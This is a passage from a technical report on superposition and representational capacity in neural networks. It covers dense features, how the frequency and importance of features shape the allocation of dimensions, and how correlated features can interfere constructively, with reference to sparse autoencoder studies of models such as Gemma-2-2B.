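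The capacity theorems apply to each input separately, so persistence alone does not change the required width. If 2,000 context-wide features each apply to 1 percent of documents, an average of 20 are on at a time, and all 20 count towards k. But persistence does affect the errors. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, 20 active features with random directions shift each readout by about √(20/10,000), or 0.045, and the shift is the same at every token as long as the same 20 stay on. Averaging a readout over 1,000 tokens would reduce independent errors by a factor of about 32, but would not reduce this shift.

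### A dense component that SAEs cannot learn

An SAE can represent a dense feature if it occupies one direction. Dense activity that fills hundreds of directions is out of reach, because the SAE would need too many latents at once. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, propose that activations contain a component of this kind:

a = Σ f_i w_i + Dense(a)

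Dense(a) could be random noise, features without a fixed direction, or anything else that does not fit into a few dimensions.

The proposal builds on a result by Gao and colleagues. As they added latents, the reconstruction error fell along a smooth curve that fitted well only if it levelled off above zero. They had not expected this, because a large enough SAE could in principle reconstruct every input perfectly. One explanation they offered was that part of the activations is noise. In a test on pure noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small, the error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04. It fell much faster for real activations, where the exponent was −0.26.

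Engels and colleagues split the error of existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it cannot. The linear part made up 15 to 72 percent of the error's variance. In middle layers of Gemma 2, larger SAEs with the same number of active latents had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. The researchers interpret the linear part as a mixture of Dense(a) and features that the SAE has not learned yet, and the nonlinear part as mostly error that the SAE itself introduces. A larger SAE misses fewer features, so the linear error that would remain in an infinitely large SAE is an estimate of Dense(a), and extending the curves suggests that some would remain.

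This estimate assumes that the SAE's errors are not a linear function of the activations. If they partly are, the method overestimates Dense(a). The method also extrapolates the curves far beyond the largest SAE, where a long tail of rare features could look much like a constant. To check the method, Engels and colleagues applied it to artificial activations made by adding noise to an SAE's reconstructions. The estimated dense component correlated at 0.98 with the amount of noise. The same check failed on sums of random directions, so the method may work only when the features are arranged like SAE latents. The evidence is consistent with a dense component but does not establish one.

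If Dense(a) is noise that fills all directions evenly, it weakens the capacity bounds only slightly. If it accounts for a share q of the variance in the activations, it multiplies both the variance of each readout's error and the width needed for typical inputs by 1/(1 − q). In experiments by Luo and colleagues, an ordinary SAE with about 20 active latents left 27 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B unexplained. Even if all of that were dense noise, the layer would need to be only 37 percent wider. Dense(a) would matter more if the network computed with it, because the theorems cover only features with fixed directions.

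### What dense features cost

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and a million sparse features, of which 30 are active at a time. If we add 100 dense on/off features, each on for 40 percent of tokens, an average of 40 of these are on at once, and the total number of active features, k, rises from 30 to 70. Under a worst-case guarantee, where width grows with k², the layer must be (70/30)², or about 5.4 times, as wide. If all 100 dense features can be on at once, k is 130 and the factor is almost 19.

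For typical inputs, Vompa's formula with an error of 1/2 and a failure probability of 1 percent gives about 4,600 neurons at k = 30 and 10,700 at k = 70. The dense features therefore raise the requirement to just above the size of the layer. If each readout subtracts a constant so that the dense features each count as +1/2 or −1/2, their squared values add up to 25 instead of 40, and about 8,400 neurons are enough.

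A better solution is for the network to give the dense features 100 perpendicular directions of their own and keep all the sparse features perpendicular to those directions. The dense features then cause no interference, however often they are on and whatever values they take. This uses 1 percent of the layer's dimensions and leaves 9,900 for the sparse features, which need 4,600.

The table shows how both approaches scale for typical inputs:

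| Dense features | Average k | Width if all features share dimensions | Width if dense features have their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 5,200 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 70 | 10,700 | 4,700 |
| 1,000 | 430 | 66,000 | 5,600 |
| 5,000 | 2,030 | 310,000 | 9,600 |
| 10,000 | 4,030 | 616,000 | 14,600 |

Dense features also cause errors in computation. In the earlier Universal AND example, each neuron received a random twentieth of the features. If 40 dense features are on, each neuron receives about two of them. With A on and B off, the readout for "A and B" is then about 2, when it should be 0. Leaving the dense features out of the random subsets fixes this, but the layer then cannot compute ANDs that involve them, such as "the text is code and the token is 'for'". One remedy is to give each dense feature used in such ANDs its own block of neurons, so the number of extra neurons grows in proportion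 to the number of these features.

About 10 dense features make little difference to storage in this layer. With 100 or more, the theory works only if the dense features get their own dimensions, which is possible up to about 5,400 dense features. Beyond that, too few dimensions remain for the formula to guarantee room for a million sparse features. The theory fails completely once dense features outnumber neurons, because the dense features must then overlap. With 20,000 of them along random directions, the typical interference is about 0.7 even after each readout subtracts its average, so a threshold cannot separate features that are on from those that are off.

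Gemma-2-2B appears to be well within the range where the patch works. Its 105 to 120 dense latents would take up about 5 percent of the last layer's 2,304 dimensions, or slightly more than half that if most are in pairs. The patch depends only on the dimension of the subspace these latents span, so they don't have to match the true dense features.

It is less clear whether the model keeps its sparse features out of that subspace. Sun and colleagues found that layers 10 to 22 share much of the same dense subspace, as we would expect if the model reserved it for dense features, but this does not show where the sparse features point. Gao and colleagues found a rough division of this kind in GPT-2 small, where about a quarter of the latents lay mostly in a quarter of the dimensions. But those latents stood out because they responded to only a few different tokens, not because they were dense.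 A more direct test would be to measure how much Gemma's sparse latents overlap with its dense subspace.

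## Unequal frequency and unequal importance

The million features in the running example are all equally common and equally important. In real text, some properties appear in almost every sentence and others once in a million words, and some errors harm a prediction much more than others. A network without room for every feature can give the most space to those that affect its loss most, so the number of features it stores may be a poor measure of how well it works.

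### How frequency and importance affect the loss

A feature's frequency, p_i, is how often it is on, and its importance, I_i, is how much an error on it increases the loss. "This word is a preposition" is a frequent feature, but a small error on it may barely change the model's prediction. "The next digit belongs to a phone number given earlier" is rare, but a model without it can only guess the digit.

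If a network drops an on/off feature and always outputs its average instead, the expected loss is I_i p_i(1−p_i). For rare features this is almost I_i p_i, so making a feature ten times rarer and ten times more important leaves the loss about the same.

Frequency and importance have different effects once features interfere. With linear readouts along directions of length 1, the overlap between two rare features i and j costs about

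(I_i p_j + I_j p_i)(w_i · w_j)²

A frequent feature interferes with others more often, and interference does more harm when it affects an important feature. Overlap is therefore most harmful between a frequent feature and an important one, and does almost no harm between two features that are both rare and unimportant.

The earlier example with two features on one neuron shows when sharing is worthwhile. Suppose both features have frequency p, but the second is r times as important as the first. Sharing fails only when both are on, which gives an expected loss of (1 + r)p². Dropping the second feature gives an expected loss of rp(1−p), so sharing has the lower loss if r is above p/(1−2p). By the same argument, the first feature should be dropped if r is above (1−2p)/p. At p = 0.1, the two features should share the neuron if neither is more than 8 times as important as the other. At p = 0.01,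 the limit is 98 times.

In this example, rarity alone is not a reason to drop a feature. If the features are equally important but have different frequencies, sharing adds 2p_1p_2 to the loss and dropping the second feature adds p_2(1−p_2). When p_2 is small, both amounts are roughly proportional to it, so the second feature is still worth storing as long as p_1 is below about 1/2.

With more features, rarity can matter. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two neurons on five equally important features, each active 5 percent of the time, and the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, until the network dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Storing the fifth feature makes the other four interfere with one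 another even when the fifth is off. As the fifth feature becomes rarer, this interference stays the same but the benefit of storing the feature shrinks.

### Dedicated, shared and dropped features

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a network should divide its space when features differ in importance. They define the capacity of a feature as

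C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. This is the fraction of a dimension that the feature receives, and it is equivalent to a measure that Elhage and colleagues call dimensionality. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has 0. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each of three directions at 120 degrees has 2/3. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, the number of neurons. Any division of m into shares between 0 and 1 is geometrically possible.

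Limited capacity must therefore be divided among the features. If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for one feature than for another, moving capacity from the second to the first lowers the total loss. At the optimum, this marginal benefit is equal for all features that share dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is above this common level even at a capacity of 1, and gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that level even at 0.

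To calculate the allocation exactly, Scherlis and colleagues used a network whose neurons each square a weighted sum of the features. Its task is to output a single number, Σ I_i f_i², so the importance I_i is here the weight of a feature in the correct answer. The features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their fourth moment, the average of f_i⁴, is κ. The expected squared error is then

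(κ − 1) Σ (‖w_i‖² − I_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

The first part is the error in the squares that the answer should contain. The second part comes from unwanted products such as f_1f_2, which appear when directions overlap. Features that are usually zero and occasionally large have a high κ, and their products are almost always zero. Overlap therefore adds little error compared with leaving a feature out.

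The best capacity for each feature when κ is above 3 is

C_i = ((κ − 1)/(κ − 3)) · (I_i/t) − 2/(κ − 3)

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The cutoff t is whatever number makes the capacities add up to m. Features with an importance above t get their own dimension, those between 2t/(κ − 1) and t share dimensions, and the rest are dropped.

For example, with 100 neurons, κ = 100 and a few thousand features whose importance falls as 1/i, the formula gives the 25 most important features a dimension each. About 1,200 more share the other 75 dimensions, and the rest are dropped.

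When the fourth moment κ is 3, the two limits meet and the middle group disappears. At 3 or below, the optimal network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignores the others. A normal distribution has a fourth moment of 3. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has a fourth moment of 1/p after rescaling to variance 1, so sharing becomes worthwhile when p is below 1/3. If the active values are instead uniformly distributed on an interval centred on 0, the fourth moment is 1.8/p and sharing becomes worthwhile when p is below 0.6.

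These thresholds assume that features have mean 0 and that the activation function is a square. On/off features don't have mean 0, and most networks use other activation functions. The calculation also assumes that all features have the same distribution, so it covers unequal importance but not unequal frequency. Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions with ReLU and with GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. They again found an abrupt change from dropped to dedicated features at mild sparsity and a shared region at high sparsity.

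The toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which reconstructs every feature instead of computing one number, behaved somewhat differently in the same tests. Over a wide range of importance, a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2, the value for two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share its dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. Both models produce the same three outcomes, but the boundaries between these outcomes depend on the task.

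### A million features with a heavy tail

The frequencies of words roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common word occurs about 1/i times as often as the most common one. If features follow the same pattern, with p_i = 0.5/i for a million features, the most common is on half the time and the rarest once in two million inputs. The average number active at once is

0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 7.2

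The 50 most common features supply nearly a third of these:

| Rank of the features | Share of all features | Average number on | Share of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 0.005% | 2.2 | 31% |
| 51 to 10,000 | 1% | 2.6 | 37% |
| 10,001 to 500,000 | 49% | 2.0 | 27% |
| 500,001 to 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.3 | 5% |

The storage constructions still work, because the width they need depends on how many features are on, not which ones. If the features are independent, fewer than one input in 40,000 has more than 20 features on. For k = 20, an allowed error of 1/2 and a failure probability of 1 percent, Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 neurons.

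Unequal frequencies also allow an arrangement with less interference. Giving the 50 most common features their own perpendicular dimensions, as in the previous section, reduces the average number of interfering features from 7.2 to 4.9. Random directions are therefore safe for a heavy-tailed distribution, but not the best choice.

### How the loss falls with width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore studied unequal feature frequencies in a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. All features were equally important, and in most experiments their frequencies followed a power law, p_i ∝ 1/i^β, where a larger β means a steeper decline. They controlled superposition through weight decay, a training rule that shrinks a network's weights. Strong weight decay left little superposition. A reversed rule that pushed each feature's vector towards length 1 made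 the network store all the features.

With little superposition, the network stores roughly the m most common features and drops the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. For β above 1 and many more features than neurons, this total is proportional to 1/m^(β−1). At β = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 percent.

With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. In a network of width m, the squared overlap between well-separated directions is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. In networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 neurons, the loss fell as a power of 1/m. The exponent was 1.0 for β = 1.2, 1.01 when frequencies declined exponentially with rank, and 0.89 when they declined linearly. The number of features active at once changed the size of the loss but not the exponent.

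This pattern does not hold for a steep power law. For β above about 1.5, the loss fell roughly as 1/m^(2(β−1)), so at β = 1.8 the exponent was 1.6 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a limit of about m²/2 on the number of directions that can be equally well separated. Features beyond that limit overlap heavily, and their total frequency is proportional to 1/m^(2(β−1)).

This explanation is incomplete. If the loss is the sum of a part that falls as 1/m and a part that falls faster, the 1/m part should dominate in wide networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that training reduces the errors on common features so much that errors on rare features dominate instead. However, they describe the rule as an observation and have not derived it. When they repeated the experiment with m²/2 larger than the number of features, the exponent still rose with β, but by less than the rule predicts.

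They then compared the toy model with four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the language models' loss on four collections of text as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^x, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and collection. The fitted exponent x was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for the Chinchilla models.

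This comparison treats each token as a feature and measures overlaps only in the output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for each token. Token frequencies follow a power law with β close to 1. If the models stored only the most common tokens, their loss would fall logarithmically with width, which is much slower than the observed decrease. The output layer also has a direction of substantial length for every token, so none appears to be dropped. The average squared overlap falls roughly as 1/m.

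The results are good evidence for superposition among output tokens, but they do not show how a middle layer treats rare concepts. An exponent near 1 could have other causes, because wider language models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss comes from processing in the layers, and assume this part falls at a similar rate.

### Measured frequencies of latents

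SAEs can be used to estimate how often features occur inside a model. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. They counted how often each latent was active on 100,000 new tokens and ranked the latents by frequency. In the middle of the ranking, frequency fell as a power law with β between 1.00 and 1.20. The rarest latents were rarer than this power law predicts.

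Latents from search models have a similar distribution. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on models that match queries to documents, then treated the latents as words. A group of latents occurred in almost every document of a large collection. The frequencies of the other latents approximately followed Zipf's law but fell less steeply than those of real words.

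Clavié and colleagues also tested whether these frequencies were useful by ranking documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words, using latents in place of words. On a standard set of search tests, this scored 0.526 for one model, compared with 0.521 for the model's own method, and raised an older model's score from 0.415 to 0.474. This suggests that rare latents, like rare words, carry specific information about a document.

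Both studies support a heavy tail, but the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features. An SAE can merge several rare features into one more common latent or miss them. The steep drop among the rarest latents may therefore reflect the limits of SAEs as much as the model's features.

### Why SAEs miss rare features

In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues with unequal frequencies, most types of SAE found only about 8 percent of the features and the best found 43 percent, yet every type explained about 71 percent of the variance. These results are compatible because the features' frequencies varied widely, from about 3 activations per million inputs to 6 per hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8 percent of features therefore accounted for about 55 percent of all activations, and the most common 43 percent for almost 99 percent.

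SAEs trained on real models show a similar bias. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that reconstruction error was lower for common short sequences of tokens than for rare ones. The most common tokens tended to each have their own latent, while rarer tokens shared one. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritise consistent features, found that latents that activated frequently were more likely to reappear when training was repeated. The relationship was stronger in larger SAEs.

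Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason for this bias. Let T(s) be the total frequency of all features except the s most common. They prove that a nearly optimal SAE with s latents recovers every feature for which

p_i ≥ C · T(s)

where C is a constant that does not depend on s or n. The proof assumes that the SAE allows the right number of active latents and that any two features sometimes occur without each other. As s grows, T(s) shrinks, so the guarantee extends to rarer and rarer features.

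For frequencies like those of real latents, the guarantee is very weak. If p_i is proportional to 1/i^β, the guarantee covers on the order of s^(1−1/β) features. With 131,072 latents and unstated constants set to 1, this is about 360 features at β = 2 but only 7 at β = 1.2. In the example with p_i = 0.5/i, T(s) is about 1, which exceeds every feature's frequency, so at C = 1 the theorem guarantees nothing. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover many more features than the theorem guarantees.

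Their experiments on real models were also more encouraging. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, and common latents were more likely to have one. When SAEs were trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of their directions matched, again mostly those common in both collections. The features an SAE finds therefore depend partly on its training text.

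Better training methods can recover more of the tail. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested SAEs on 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. They scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. The best type of SAE scored about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear readout could detect these features better than the SAEs did.

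On the same benchmark, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compared a new method, BeFOND, with standard SAEs trained with modifications to revive inactive latents. The modifications improved recovery even among the rarest fifth of features, and BeFOND did better still at every frequency level. So an ordinary SAE's failure to find a rare feature is weak evidence that the network has dropped it.

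### What happens to the capacity bounds

The upper bounds on width still hold when features differ in frequency and importance, but the lower bounds can weaken because a network can leave out features that hardly affect its loss. How much narrower this lets the network be depends on the task.

Leaving features out saves little storage. Garg and colleagues' lower bound for linear readouts grows only with log(n/k). At k = 7, dropping 99 percent of a million features reduces this logarithm from 11.9 to 7.3.

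For computation, the savings can be much larger. Adler and Shavit's lower bound grows roughly as the square root of the number of ANDs. Suppose a network only has to be right on 90 percent of the occasions when one of a million listed ANDs is true. It can then compute the most common ones and ignore the others. The table applies their counting formula to the ANDs that remain, with two layers and 8 bits per weight as before:

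| Frequency of the i-th AND | ANDs needed to cover 90% of occasions | Lower bound on width |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 900,000 | 1,016 |
| Proportional to 1/i | 237,000 | 493 |
| Proportional to 1/i^1.2 | 7,300 | 72 |

The exponents in the last two rows span the range that Peter and Søgaard measured for latents. Even within this range, the bound changes by a factor of almost 7. Nobody has measured how often the ANDs that a language model computes are true, so the appropriate exponent is unknown. If the rare ANDs were also the most important, the network could not ignore them and the bound would be closer to its original value.

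### Capacity weighted by frequency

Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers call capacity. Most results in this report count features, so a feature that is on half the time counts as much as one that is on once in two million inputs. A measure that reflects the loss would instead weight how well the network recovers each feature by the cost of dropping it:

Q = Σ I_i p_i(1−p_i) R_i² / Σ I_i p_i(1−p_i)

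Here R_i² is the accuracy of the readout for feature i, as defined earlier, so Q is the share of the avoidable squared error that the network avoids.

In the example with p_i = 0.5/i and equal importance, a network that perfectly stores only the 10,000 most common features, 1 percent of the total, has a Q of 0.66, while one that perfectly stores only the other 990,000 has a Q of 0.34.

Frequency also changes which features a linear readout can recover. The capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues can account for this if we first multiply each direction by the standard deviation of its feature, which is about √p_i for a rare on/off feature. The formula then gives the squared correlation between a feature and a linear readout along its direction, and the sum over all features is still at most m. With 10,000 neurons and random directions, the squared correlation is 0.99 for the tenth most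 common feature, about 0.5 for the 740th and below 0.01 for the 100,000th. Linear readouts can therefore work well for common features even when their average accuracy over all features is close to zero.

Calculating Q for a language model would require estimating each feature's importance, which is harder than estimating its frequency. One approach is to remove a feature's direction and measure how much the prediction error rises on the tokens where the feature is on, but this would also remove parts of overlapping features. The result would also depend on the choice of text, since a feature for a programming language might be common in one collection and absent from another. Because Q is an average, a network could score close to 1 while failing on a rare feature that matters greatly to a few users, such as a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs.

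## Features that tend to be active together

The calculations so far mostly let features switch on independently, but many real features occur together. A text that mentions a goalkeeper is more likely than most to mention a penalty. Two on/off features are positively correlated if both are on more often than independence predicts, which means that their covariance,

P(both on) − p_1 p_2

is above zero. Dividing the covariance by the two features' standard deviations gives their correlation, which is at most 1.

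Superposition relies on overlapping features rarely being active together, so positive correlation between features often makes it work worse. But Prieto and colleagues found that a network can arrange correlated features so that their overlap helps recover them.

### Two correlated features on one neuron

In the earlier example, two features share a neuron by pointing in opposite directions, and the ReLU readout fails only when both are on. If each has probability 0.01 and they are independent, the readout fails on 1 input in 10,000. If instead each is on for half of the inputs where the other is on, it fails on 1 input in 200, which is 50 times as often, even though neither feature is more common.

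The network could instead store both features in the same direction, w_1 = w_2 = 1. The activation is then the number of features that are on, and the linear readout a/2 is exact when both are on or both are off. When only one is on, the readout gives 1/2 for each, because the activation does not show which one it is. The table gives R² for each feature:

| Arrangement | Independent features | Each on half the time the other is |
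|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, ReLU readout | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Same direction, linear readout | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For rare features, giving both features the same direction is better once each is on more than a third of the time that the other is. This result depends on measuring squared error, which counts a reading of 1/2 as a small mistake. If the network had to classify each feature as on or off, the two arrangements would produce the same number of wrong answers in the right-hand column.

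### How interference can help

Prieto and colleagues explain the benefit with a network that reads each feature along its own direction. Without a ReLU, the readout of feature i is

w_i · a = ‖w_i‖² f_i + X_i

Here X_i is the interference. If e_i is the error that remains, f_i minus the readout, then rearranging gives

X_i = (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i − e_i

This holds for any set of directions. It is useful when the error is zero, because the interference is then a fixed multiple of the feature. The shorter the direction w_i, the more of the reading comes from other features.

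The error can be zero if the n × n covariance matrix of the features has rank r ≤ m. Measured from their averages, the feature values always lie in an r-dimensional subspace, and if r is below n, some features are predictable from others. The overlaps w_i · w_j form another n × n matrix, whose rank is at most m. When r ≤ m, the directions can be chosen so that this second matrix projects onto the subspace. A projection leaves everything already in the subspace unchanged, so every feature can be read exactly by adding a constant to each readout to account for the averages.

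For example, suppose four features are always on together and share one neuron, with w_i = 1/2 for each. When they are on, the activation is 2 and each readout is 1. A quarter of each readout comes from the feature itself and three quarters from the other three, consistent with the formula for ‖w_i‖² = 1/4. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. If only one of the four were on, all four readouts would be 1/4.

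In real data, a few principal components (uncorrelated combinations of the features, ordered by variance) often account for most of the variance, although the covariance matrix rarely has exactly low rank. The best linear network of width m keeps the top m components, and its average total squared error equals the variance of the rest. This error can make inactive features look slightly active. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove these small false activations, so one network can use both constructive interference and filtering.

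The two methods need weights of very different sizes. A network that filters out interference needs ‖w_i‖² ≈ 1 for each feature it stores, because the signal has to come from the feature itself, so the squared lengths add up to about n. For a projection, the squared lengths are the diagonal entries of the overlap table, which always add up to the dimension of the subspace. That dimension is m when the network uses its full width. With n = 10,000 features and m = 800 neurons, the totals are about 10,000 for filtering and 800 for projection. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours constructive interference. The comparison assumes that the same weights store and read each feature. A network with separate readout weights could use shorter directions and compensate with longer readouts.

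### Twelve features in a cycle

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features named after the months. For each input, they picked a point on a circle and switched on each month with a probability that fell with its distance from that point, so neighbouring months were often on together. With the default settings in their appendix, about four of the 12 features are on at once, so the experiment tests correlation more than sparsity.

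A network without a ReLU projected the features onto the top principal components at every width, which placed the months in order around a circle. With a ReLU, the network learned the same arrangement at widths below 6. At widths from 6 to 10, it instead stored the months as opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the negative interference. Six neurons are exactly enough for six such pairs, and months half a year apart are rarely active together. At a width of 12, each month had its own dimension and the arrangement no longer reflected the cycle.

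The same change occurred when the correlations followed a figure of eight or the surface of a sphere. The two kinds of network learned similar overlaps when they had two or three neurons, but different overlaps when they had eight. Correlations therefore affect the feature directions most when the layer has few neurons. With more neurons, the network tends to filter, at least without weight decay.

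Elhage and colleagues tested correlated features in 2022. They grouped features into sets, so that one random draw decided whether a whole set was off, and each active feature received its own random strength. Their networks seemed to store correlated features at right angles if there was room, and otherwise side by side, or only as a sum when even that took too much space. In a larger network with two correlated sets, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition.

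In another of their experiments, three pairs of correlated features shared a plane. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became less sparse, each pair collapsed onto a single direction.

Features within a pair were strongly correlated, at about 0.75 when the features were rare, but the pairs were independent. The sums of the three pairs carried 7/8 of the total variance, but two dimensions can represent only two of those sums, which carry 58 percent. Prieto and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that every principal component in that experiment carries significant variance, so a projection makes the members of a pair indistinguishable. Constructive interference requires correlations that extend across many features, so that a few components can describe them.

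### Words from Wikipedia

To get known features with realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common ones such as prepositions. Each sample covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and each feature recorded whether a particular word appeared in them. This format, called a bag of words, ignores word order and counts. They used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with a ReLU and the same weights for storing and reading features. They trained it on about 1.6 million samples and validated it on another 180,000.

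January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the top two principal components of the features for the twelve months arrange the months in a circle in calendar order. In a network with 1,000 neurons, the learned directions of the months also formed a circle. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

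Seasonal words pointed towards the months they occur with. "Christmas" on its own produced a reading of only about 0.2, and words such as "December" added much of the rest. A text that listed all twelve months did not produce a false reading for "Christmas", because the months' effects on it nearly cancelled.

Words connected with the Beatles show the effect more strongly, because they are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. The R² for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames was near zero when each was the only word in the input, but above 0.5 in real samples. In 81 percent of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", its reading was closer to 1 than when the word appeared alone. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias suppressed the false reading. The same bias also lowers the reading of a word that appears with words it rarely accompanies.

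The months circle can arise without a ReLU network, and even when months don't appear together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) studies word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. These vectors follow the principal components of a table showing how much more often each pair of words occurs together than expected by chance. If the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, the components are sine and cosine waves around the year. The slowest pair of waves traces a circle, and the faster ones add ripples, which Prieto and colleagues also saw in a third dimension.

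When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained two months, the months still formed a circle at moderate embedding dimensions. Many other words vary with the seasons, and their correlations with the months are enough to keep the months in order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives a sphere for celestial objects. These results support the claim that correlations can produce such shapes. Related circles have also turned up in language models.

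But a circle does not show how much the months overlap. Twelve almost perpendicular directions would also form a circle when projected onto their top two components, if their slight overlaps followed the right pattern. As the bag-of-words networks got wider, the months moved closer to perpendicular, while the Roman numerals I to X, which are rarer, still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

### Linear and nonlinear superposition

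Prieto and colleagues say a feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with those of other features and a linear readout can still recover it to a chosen accuracy. It is in nonlinear superposition if some readout reaches that accuracy but no linear one does. The two independent features on one neuron are in nonlinear superposition for any required R² between 0.5 and 0.99.

In a network with 800 neurons and a required accuracy of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition, so about 5,400 words presumably reached 0.5 with neither readout. By this count, filtering accounts for many more words than linear readouts do, although the 522 would matter more if words were weighted by frequency.

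The number 522 may also overstate the role of correlation. It is smaller than the network's width, so the network could have given each of these words its own dimension. Any overlap, however small, meets the definition, and frequent words are easier to recover linearly even when features are independent. "Beatles" is better evidence of constructive interference because the same word was read with and without its usual context.

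With 200 neurons, words of the same kind, such as verbs, names or sports terms, formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 neurons, but as predicted, adding weight decay at that width brought them back. Language model training usually includes weight decay too, which makes constructive interference more plausible in those models.

Clusters do not show that a network has stored the clustered words accurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed meaningful groups, and at 200 neurons the science words split into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. A network can place a word near related words, and use this to predict it from context, without keeping enough information to determine whether that particular word was present.

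The clusters and circles also appeared with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and in a small transformer trained to report which words had appeared so far in a text. All of these networks were trained to store and return a list, without computing anything new from it. If a network computed "Beatles AND 1964" from a reading that came mostly from "Lennon", the result could be wrong whenever the usual correlation failed. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much constructive interference a network can tolerate when it computes.

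Words are also imperfect substitutes for features. They are useful because their on/off values are known, but many features of a language model are more abstract. Each sample combined 20 lines or paragraphs, so features that are active in the same sample may rarely be active on the same token. Prieto and colleagues describe their setting as intentionally simple and have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

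### Correlated latents in language models

Latents in a real language model show a link between co-activation and direction. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Using 50,000 documents, they counted how often latents were active in the same block of 256 tokens and grouped the latents by these counts. They also grouped the latents by the angles between their directions and compared the two groupings.

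The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled groups. In a second test, a classifier predicted a latent's co-activation group from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. With two groups, one roughly covered code and mathematics and the other English text.

These figures leave almost no doubt that a relationship exists, but they don't measure how strong it is. With thousands of latents, even a modest tendency would be many standard deviations from chance. Being active in the same block of 256 tokens is also a much looser condition than being active on the same token, and features interfere with each other only when they are active on the same token.

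*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measured co-activation on the same input. It defines the effective interference between two latents as the overlap of their directions, multiplied by how often both are active and by the average product of their values when both are active. Two latents with a large overlap have no effective interference if they are never active together. Positive effective interference means the latents' contributions to the reconstruction reinforce each other.

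In one study, SAEs with 16,384 latents, 40 of them active at a time, were trained on a layer of Pythia-160M. In the most restricted version, each latent used the same unit-length direction for encoding and decoding, and there was no bias. During training, overlaps across the whole set of latents grew, while effective interference fell from its peak. Latents that were often active together became nearly perpendicular, much like the sets of correlated features studied by Elhage and colleagues.

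When the encoder could use different directions from the decoder, pairs of latents that were often and strongly active together tended to have decoder directions that overlapped positively. Reinforcement between latents then exceeded cancellation by about 15 to 25 percent of the reconstruction's squared length. Each latent's encoder direction stayed almost perpendicular to the other latents' decoder directions, so the overlap barely affected the estimates of each latent's activation.

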